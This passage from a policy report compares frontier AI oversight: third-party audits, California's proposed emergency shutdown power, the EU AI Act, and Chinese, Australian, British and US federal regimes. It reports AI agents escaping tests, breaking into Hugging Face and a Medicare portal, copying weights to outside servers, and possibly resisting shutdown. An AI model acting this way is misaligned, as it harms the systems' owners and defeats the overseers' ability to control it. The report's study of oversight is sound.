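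Damages also come too late for people who have died, and if an engineered disease killed millions, the courts might be unable to handle the survivors' claims. Nuclear operators must carry insurance to be licensed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down before anyone is hurt.

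## Independent audits and the power to stop a model

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every American nuclear plant, so it can learn of problems without relying on the operator. No state has inspectors inside a frontier developer or can order a developer to switch off a model. Legislators have considered using outside auditors instead of inspectors, and California may soon consider an emergency power to stop a model.

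### How an audit would run

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent third-party auditor once a year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

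The auditor writes a signed report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The auditor must describe any important departure and the company's reason for it, judge whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority, and disclose any conflicts of interest of their own. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. A bad report has no automatic consequence, and the attorney general would still have to sue for a fine.

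A compliance audit checks whether a company did what the law and its own safety framework require. Suppose a framework commits the company to ask each new model 200 questions about making pathogens, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 60% correctly. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the test, that the model scored 55% and that the right manager approved the release. But the auditor isn't asked to judge whether 60% is a sensible limit or whether the questions measure danger at all.

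An evaluation goes further, because the outsider tests the model and reaches an independent view of its risks. Anthropic proposed something close to this in June 2026. Outside evaluators would use the company's most capable models and read its unredacted risk report. In a published review, they would say whether they agreed with the company's conclusions and whether its redactions were justified. In an essay the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to aircraft and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that fails such tests. Anthropic already does much of this testing, so the rule would cost it less than it would cost a rival that doesn't.

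Either kind of audit needs a standard. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had these for decades, but AI auditors mostly lack them. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing one of California's bills. Until detailed standards exist, two competent auditors could examine the same company and disagree about whether it passed.

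### California's route from SB 1047 to the 2026 laws

The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to get a yearly outside audit from 2026, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down, which the developer itself would have operated. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order, or for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training if a violation caused harm or an imminent danger. For the cheapest models the bill covered, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum fine under SB 53. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but argued that the bill could curtail useful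 innovation at the largest companies, CalMatters reports.

After the veto, California legislators kept removing audit requirements from bills. An early version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but legislators dropped that requirement to placate opponents. They also cut audits from bills on companion chatbots and on bias in medical software. The Assembly committee concluded in July 2026 that legislators had enough interest in auditing but no framework for deciding who could do it and by what standards. Part of the problem was that no company had to hire an AI auditor, so few people became one, and opponents could then cite the shortage as a reason not to require audits.

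SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, try to create the auditing profession first. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the original SB 813 would have had state-approved private bodies certify models, and a court hearing an injury claim would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A later draft created a seven-member state commission to write standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Legislators dropped both the presumption and the commission.

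The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. Companies don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

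Under AB 1405, from January 1, 2029, only people and firms on a state register may sell audits of AI systems' compliance with state law, and the state can remove an auditor for misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators softened a rule that would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while they are working on the audit. The law also bars auditors from auditing a company if another relationship with it would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but this might not cover an auditor who only hopes to work there the following year.

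After the year's agent break-ins, Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that his September 18 order moved up the deadline for the verification criteria to May 1, 2027 and set a deadline of December 1, 2027 for the main work on the register.

### The November report and the 30 days

The same order called for the recommendations in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on November 18. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI governance.

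They recommend much more than the two new laws provide. The state would set minimum safety and security standards, which companies now choose for themselves. Licensed verification organizations would examine every large developer continuously and send the state their unredacted findings. Companies would have to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt, in most cases within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that the burden of proof would fall on the company. If it couldn't show that it met the standards, a court could forbid it to develop models further until it did. That is a far heavier consequence than Illinois's fines. Wiblin strongly supports the plan and hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI safety.

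CalMatters reports that the experts considered only catastrophic risk, so these audits wouldn't look at discrimination or at chatbots' effects on children. Some of the experts argue that auditors trained on catastrophic risk could assess other harms later.

On November 23 Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). If they don't, he expects his successor to finish the job, but "five, six months later" (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

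By December 5 the legislature hadn't voted on any of this. Its newly elected members were due to take their seats on December 7. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that on December 1 Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills. He didn't name them, but State Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, and Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed state standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom planned to order agencies to start preparing for the laws before any had passed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law, will probably decide whether to call a special session.

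When a law takes effect depends on how it is passed. A law passed in the ordinary 2027 session would normally take effect in January 2028, while one passed in a special session takes effect about three months after the session ends. Lawmakers can make a law effective immediately with two-thirds of the votes in both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, but they would need nearly all of their members, so a few doubtful ones could demand a weaker bill.

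### Whether an auditor can afford to find fault

In October 2026 Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, so that the companies will want to keep working with them. METR has said that it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free access to their models, so the pressure can't come only from fees. Evaluators also need a company's permission to test its future models, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism.

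The effect of this kind of pressure is hard to measure, because outsiders rarely know what an honest auditor would have found. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured it in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state's regulator.

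The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

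Auditors hired by the factories reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They found that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeated measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread among factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

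This is strong evidence that the way auditors get work can corrupt their results, even when they are measuring something as concrete as smoke. It supports the November report's suggestion that California consider assigning evaluators itself instead of letting companies hire them. It also suggests that SB 813's rule against payment by results doesn't go far enough, since a factory in Gujarat didn't need to pay for a good reading when it could hire a different auditor the next year.

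The experiment is a less reliable guide to how well the remedy would work for AI. Gujarat had many auditors and hundreds of factories, whereas few companies build frontier models and very few organizations can evaluate them. A random draw among three evaluators would send each back to the same company every few years, and might send specialists in cyberattacks to look for biological risks. The researchers could check an auditor by sending someone else to the same chimney. A state could have a second evaluator repeat a test on the same model, but the two might disagree because they prompted the model differently, even if both were honest. The researchers also changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the results don't show how much California would gain from changing only how evaluators are assigned.

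The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a factory. In a separate experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists had the regulator roughly double its inspections of some factories. Inspectors found more violations, but average pollution barely fell, because the regulator reserved its penalties mainly for extreme cases. An honest audit of a frontier developer might likewise change little if the company expected no more than a fine.

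New York doesn't require audits, but its plan to review companies' frameworks avoids much of the financial conflict of interest. State money and private donations fund the Binghamton University center that will help with the reviews, and large developers must share the enforcement office's costs whatever the office concludes about them. The problem of access remains, because the law doesn't oblige companies to let the center test their models.

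### How an emergency shutdown would work

Under the November recommendations, each large developer would need a tested plan for stopping its models, a power that Newsom's office calls a "kill switch." *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes plans, worked out with the cloud companies that run the models, to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent evaluators would regularly check whether the plan works, including whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers first.

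If something went wrong, the developer would have to contain it. The state could step in only if the danger was imminent and the company couldn't or wouldn't act. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News summary of a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, gives the trigger as an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control.

Officials would need "compelling evidence" to stop a model. American law has no settled meaning for that phrase, so legislators would have to say whether the evidence must show that a catastrophe is likely or only that it is possible. A 5% chance of an attack that would black out several states is a good reason to turn off a model for a day, but it would fail any test that required the attack to be more likely than not.

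The order would take effect at once and require the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. If an agent were attacking hospitals, officials might order the developer to cut agents off from the internet while leaving the chatbot running. The developer could challenge the order in court and ask a judge to suspend it, but would have to obey in the meantime. The state would have to lift the order when the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance.

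Lifting an order to stop a model could be the slowest part of the process. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. The plane didn't return to service in the United States until late 2020, because the agency first had to understand the fault and approve a repair. Nobody can inspect a model's weights and identify the faulty part, so a developer might struggle to prove that the danger was over. Requiring the state to lift the order once the *imminent* danger has passed is easier on the company, but it could put a model back into use before anyone knows what went wrong.

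A shutdown power would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which was over before OpenAI noticed it. An order helps only if somebody detects the danger while it is still developing, which depends on the company monitoring its agents and reporting quickly. When an agent escaped during training in September, an automatic stop built into OpenAI's systems would have acted faster than any official. The tested shutdown plans may therefore prevent more harm than the state's power to give orders.

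### A cap on AI that develops AI

The experts also want the state to be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. Companies would report every three months how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged that this work created a material risk of catastrophe, it could cap that share. The experts don't recommend imposing a cap now. *Newsom*, by the campaign group AI Special Session, calls for an immediate cap, arguing that the danger may become clear only when it is too late to act.

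A cap on the share of a company's computing power used for automated research lets that research grow as the company buys more chips. Under a 10% cap, a company with a million AI chips may use 100,000 of them for automated research. If it buys another million, it may use 200,000. Better algorithms would also let the same chips do more research. A fixed limit on the amount of computing power would not rise with chip purchases, but it would go out of date quickly, as compute thresholds have.

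It is also difficult to decide what counts as AI-run research. If an agent designs an experiment that runs on 10,000 chips, a narrow rule might count only the few chips running the agent. A broad rule would count all 10,000, but the company could have an employee approve each experiment and call it human research. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work like this unless the law defines AI-run research carefully. Audits would help, since an evaluator with access to staff and records could see whether the employee was making the decisions or just approving them.

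The quarterly reports would be valuable even if the state never set a cap on automated research, because officials now learn how far a developer has automated its research mainly from what the company chooses to tell them. The cap may not get into a bill. Wiblin notes that when Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority but not the cap.

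### Objections

A governor with the power to shut down a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people could misuse that power to threaten a company that had offended the governor's party or whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers about an election. A shutdown order issued for either reason would be unlawful under the requirement of imminent danger, but it would take effect before a judge reviewed it. Businesses and hospitals that relied on the model would lose it through no fault of their own.

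In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a similar power, a federal law that let inspectors close a surface mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger, because the owner could get a prompt review afterwards. California could make its power harder to misuse by having each order expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. Companies might also argue that shutting down a chatbot suppresses speech. That argument would be stronger if the state issued the order because of what a model said than if it did so because the model attacked a power grid.

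Officials may also fail to stop a model when they should. California collects a great deal of tax from AI companies and their employees, and a mistaken shutdown would cause immediate and visible losses, while nobody could be sure that a justified one had prevented a disaster. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after China, the European Union and many others had done so.

A California order to a company can reach copies of its model on servers in Texas or Ireland, because the company controls those copies and does business in the state. Companies could argue that California is regulating beyond its borders. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states.

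A shutdown order can't reach copies that the company doesn't control. A thief might have taken the weights, an agent might have copied itself to a rented server, or the developer might have published the weights. Al Bayan reports that the recommendations acknowledge how hard it is to disable models already running on independent servers. SB 1047 required shutdown only of copies under the developer's control, which was fair to developers but didn't address the other copies. For a model with published weights, the last chance to prevent harm is before publication, so evaluating it then matters much more than the power to shut it down.

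*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The Office of Emergency Services might have an hour to decide whether an agent's behavior was a harmless fault or the start of an attack. It would probably have to ask the company, which would have the best information but also the strongest interest in the answer.

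Evaluators already working inside the company could give the state a second opinion within that hour. Wiblin reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company. The state would have to pay enough to keep staff whom those companies would also like to hire. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated that an auditor register alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Licensing evaluators, reading their findings and staffing an emergency desk at all hours would cost more. A charge on developers could cover it, as in New York. But recruiting and training staff would take time, and a legislature could pass a shutdown power long before the state had anyone qualified to use it.

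## Binding rules outside the United States

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. California is debating a similar power. The Act also obliges developers to document their models, publish some facts about them and report serious incidents. China reviews chatbots before the public can use them. Australia and the United Kingdom have no law written for frontier developers.

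### What the AI Act requires of developers

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act regulated AI by its uses and had no rules for models that can serve many uses. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a jet engine that manufacturers can install in civilian or military aircraft. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that his organization, the Future of Life Institute, pointed out the gap in 2021, and that ChatGPT made it politically impossible to ignore. Legislators then added rules for "general-purpose" models.

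The law, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is a thousandth of California's threshold. The text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives every developer of a general-purpose model four basic duties:

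- Technical documentation. The developer must keep a record of how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. It must hand this over if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, asks for it.
- Information for other companies. Firms that build products on the model must get enough documentation to understand what it can and cannot do.
- A copyright policy. The developer must use up-to-date technology to find and respect the opt-outs that authors and publishers have made under the EU's copyright directive.
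- A public summary of the training content. It must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow the AI Office's template.

Developers that publish their weights under a free license are exempt from the duties to document the model for officials and other firms, unless the model poses systemic risk. No U.S. federal statute imposes any of these duties on developers in general.

The EU's training summary gives authors more information than California's AB 2013 requires. The template asks for the names of large public data sets and the top 10% of scraped internet domains by amount of content. A newspaper publisher could learn that a developer had scraped its site, though the summary, like California's, doesn't have to list individual works. Companies were slow to comply. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that their disclosures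 remained vague, and the Commission could not yet fine them for that.

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose reach or failures could do large-scale damage to health, safety, rights or society in the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, though the Commission is reviewing this threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which allows it to cover small but capable models such as o1-mini.

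Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack.

The EU's AI Act covers risks beyond the weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that California's SB 53 covers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act defines a serious incident more broadly too, including a single death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious damage to property or the environment, without SB 53's thresholds for casualties or cost.

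### How the code of practice works

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how many days "undue delay" allows. The code of practice that the Commission published on July 10, 2025, fills in these details. Independent experts drafted it in a process with nearly a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply, and the rest must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

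The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models and a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Companies that accept the safety chapter write a safety framework, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and send the office a report on each model before release. They also agree to have outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. As in California, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, but a regulator sees its full reasoning.

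The EU code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to an outside server. American states probably wouldn't have required a report on the agent that escaped from a test and cost a software company $200,000, because nobody was hurt. Under the EU code, a signatory would have to decide whether the breach was serious, and the lack of injuries wouldn't settle the question.

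Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU's AI Act. Meta still has to obey the Act.

Signing a code doesn't protect a company from investigation. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that following a code creates no presumption of compliance. Until August 2, 2026, however, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet kept every commitment as acting in good faith.

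### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Commission can now enforce these duties. The law firm WSGR reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal talks with a company's experts. If those fail, it has formal powers that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as an escalating sequence:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information.
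- Under Article 92 it can get access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so.
- Under Article 93 it can tell the developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, as Fortune (2026) reports. The July amendment added terms for on-site inspections, but these apply to AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as the ChatGPT app.

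Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The €15 million maximum applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. Fines of up to 7% apply to practices that the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, points out that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

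Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to models and fine a company that refuses, which changes its bargaining position. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model specialized in security work, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic did not agree to share Mythos until June.

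The AI Office still needs people who can use that access. It added 38 staff in the summer to monitor developers from several continents, and a panel of 60 independent scientists advises it. Developers' employees and companies that build on their models can report violations through a confidential online tool.

The power to withdraw a model has limits that a California shutdown order would not. It covers only the EU market, so the model would keep running elsewhere, and an agent on a server in Texas could still attack a computer in Lyon. The procedure is also better suited to a defect that lasts for months than to an attack that lasts three days. And the Commission may hesitate to use its strongest powers on American companies. After it fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate competition law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports.

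Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that the AI Office had not pursued any company for misconduct by the end of August. Its first formal step was to send more than 30 companies questions about safety, copyright and transparency, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. It didn't name them. By early December the Office had not fined any company or ordered one to withdraw a model.

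### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before announcing them in July. Such early warning is a modest but real achievement. Neither company faced fines under the Act at that point, though both knew enforcement was days away.

On October 9 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, convened the scientific panel to discuss the incidents. On its advice, the AI Office sent the two companies formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organizations based in the EU, which may matter for its authority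 to act. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York but also has a Paris office.

On December 4 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said publicly only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a violation.

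### Whether the Act covers testing before release

The companies' best defense is that the agents were taking part in tests. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack to an "internal-only research model". The companies can cite three provisions of the Act.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. OpenAI would find this exemption hard to use, because a company that sells AI seldom builds a model purely for science.

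Article 2(8) is more promising for the companies because it exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Article 3(63) supports the same reading because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains.

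A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted that the Act does not apply during a test, but said it does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This policy is sensible but has little support in the text, since Article 2(8), which exempts testing, doesn't mention escapes. The article excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which seems to describe a planned trial, not an escape.

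The Commission has better arguments that its rules apply to unreleased models. A developer must notify it when a model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations, usually long before release. In the Commission's view, the duties for systemic risk also begin at that threshold. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use, and Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could answer that Article 55 applies only to makers of general-purpose models, and that an unreleased research model isn't a general-purpose model under Article 3(63).

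Whether the AI Act covered the research model may depend largely on what else OpenAI used it for. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company can count as having placed a model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. If OpenAI's engineers already relied on the model to write code, the Commission could argue that the Act covered it. If the model had only ever run in experiments, the Commission would find it much harder to overcome the exemption in Article 2(8). That exemption would also be weaker for any model in the test that OpenAI already sold in Europe, because it protects only what happens before a model reaches the market.

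The Commission's guidance doesn't bind judges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. That would probably require a fine and an appeal, and take several years. If the companies won, a developer running dangerous tests on an unreleased model would have no duties under the Act, although other EU law would still apply. Signatories to the code of practice agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but breaking that voluntary promise is not in itself a violation of the Act.

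### Which duties the EU postponed

The duties on model developers took effect on schedule, but the EU delayed most of its rules for risky uses. The amendment delaying them came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before they were due to apply. According to its preamble, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendment |
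|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | Unchanged; models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |
| Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Generated content must carry marks that software can detect | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
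| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The high-risk rules require risk management, good-quality data and human oversight. Someone in Madrid whose job application is rejected by a program must wait an extra 16 months for these protections, and may wait much longer. The rules don't apply to a system that was on the market before the new date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer who buys a program in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the rules applying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

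Since December 2, 2026, the same amendment has also banned companies from offering AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

### China's review before launch

China comes closest to requiring permission to launch. Under rules for generative AI in force since August 15, 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. This covers almost any general chatbot. The agency's provincial offices examine the paperwork and can test the model. Although the procedure is called a filing, in practice a company can't launch until the agency accepts it, a step that US federal law doesn't include.

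A 2024 technical standard requires the company to test its chatbot on at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The limit on needless refusals is a good idea that American plaintiffs and legislators could borrow, given the fear that liability will make chatbots useless.

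The standard's main category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to subvert the state. American courts would almost certainly strike down a review of this kind under the First Amendment.

The agency had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, so a review before launch needn't stop companies from releasing products. That number is weak evidence that review prevents disasters, because the tests measure what a chatbot writes and would reveal little about an agent that breaks out of a network. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese developer that tested a hacking agent internally would not have to file under them. This is roughly the gap that OpenAI and Anthropic say exists in Europe.

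### Australia after the Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

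Australia had chosen not to write a special law. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing legislation and a new AI safety institute, and dropped earlier proposals for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI. Existing law is a poor fit for the breach. Australia's privacy law requires an organization to report a serious leak of personal information that it holds, so after a break-in the duty falls on the victim. Hacking is a crime, but prosecutors would face the same question of intent that has troubled American prosecutors.

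The Australian government was planning tighter rules by November, but they did not yet bind OpenAI. Australian law still required little of frontier developers that US federal law doesn't. To learn of a similar breach within days, Australia would need a broader reporting duty than New York's, covering any case in which a developer's agent enters someone else's system without permission. It would also have to apply that duty to companies based abroad.

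### The United Kingdom's voluntary testing

The UK relies on expert testing by its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that checks frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Developers give it access by agreement. No statute requires them to, and the institute can't delay a release or fine anyone. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but has not done so. The Online Safety Act, a 2023 law on harmful content, covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web, and imposes a duty on them that US federal law doesn't. It doesn't require anyone to test a model for hacking ability or to keep control of an AI agent.

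The voluntary approach has worked better than its lack of legal force suggests. The Decoder reports that by May 2026 the institute had already tested Mythos directly, while the Commission was still negotiating over the model. Developers benefit too, because the institute can find flaws they missed but can't punish them for those flaws.

The arrangement is fragile for the same reason. A developer can withhold a model, or share it too late for test results to affect the release. Firms may cooperate partly because they hope to avoid a statute, and that incentive would fade if ministers ruled one out. The Commission now has the legal power to insist on access to models, but the British institute has had three years of practice in using such access.

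## What the US federal government can do, and who may act instead

Like Britain, the United States had no national law written for frontier developers in December 2026, and its government tests their models only by agreement. Federal agencies still have more leverage than the British institute, because most of the companies are American. The agencies can enforce consumer protection law, choose which models to buy and sometimes use emergency powers.

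### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

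The unfairness test suits escaped agents well, because people whose records are on a hacked server can't protect themselves by choosing a different chatbot. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use this test against Wyndham, a hotel chain whose weak security had let hackers steal guests' card details. But Wyndham had exposed its own customers, while OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. At Hugging Face the agents read almost no customer records, so the FTC would have to argue that much worse injury was likely.

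AI Central's newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* reports that on September 30, 2026 the FTC disclosed an investigation into how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies contain their agents and disclose incidents. The agency plans to compel testimony from executives and from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that examined several of the incidents. A year earlier the FTC had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

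The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's most common way of recovering money for consumers. Its cases tend to end in settlement orders, which often last 20 years, and a company that violates one can face large fines. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An order can also require regular outside assessments, so the FTC could use a settlement to require audits of a frontier developer without a new statute.

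Whether the FTC will go that far depends on its leaders. President Trump removed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. According to AI Central, the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. Someone who holds that view might pursue OpenAI for a misleading statement but still oppose making every developer pay for audits.

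### Testing, purchasing and emergency powers

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under voluntary agreements. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that encourages, but does not legally require, developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

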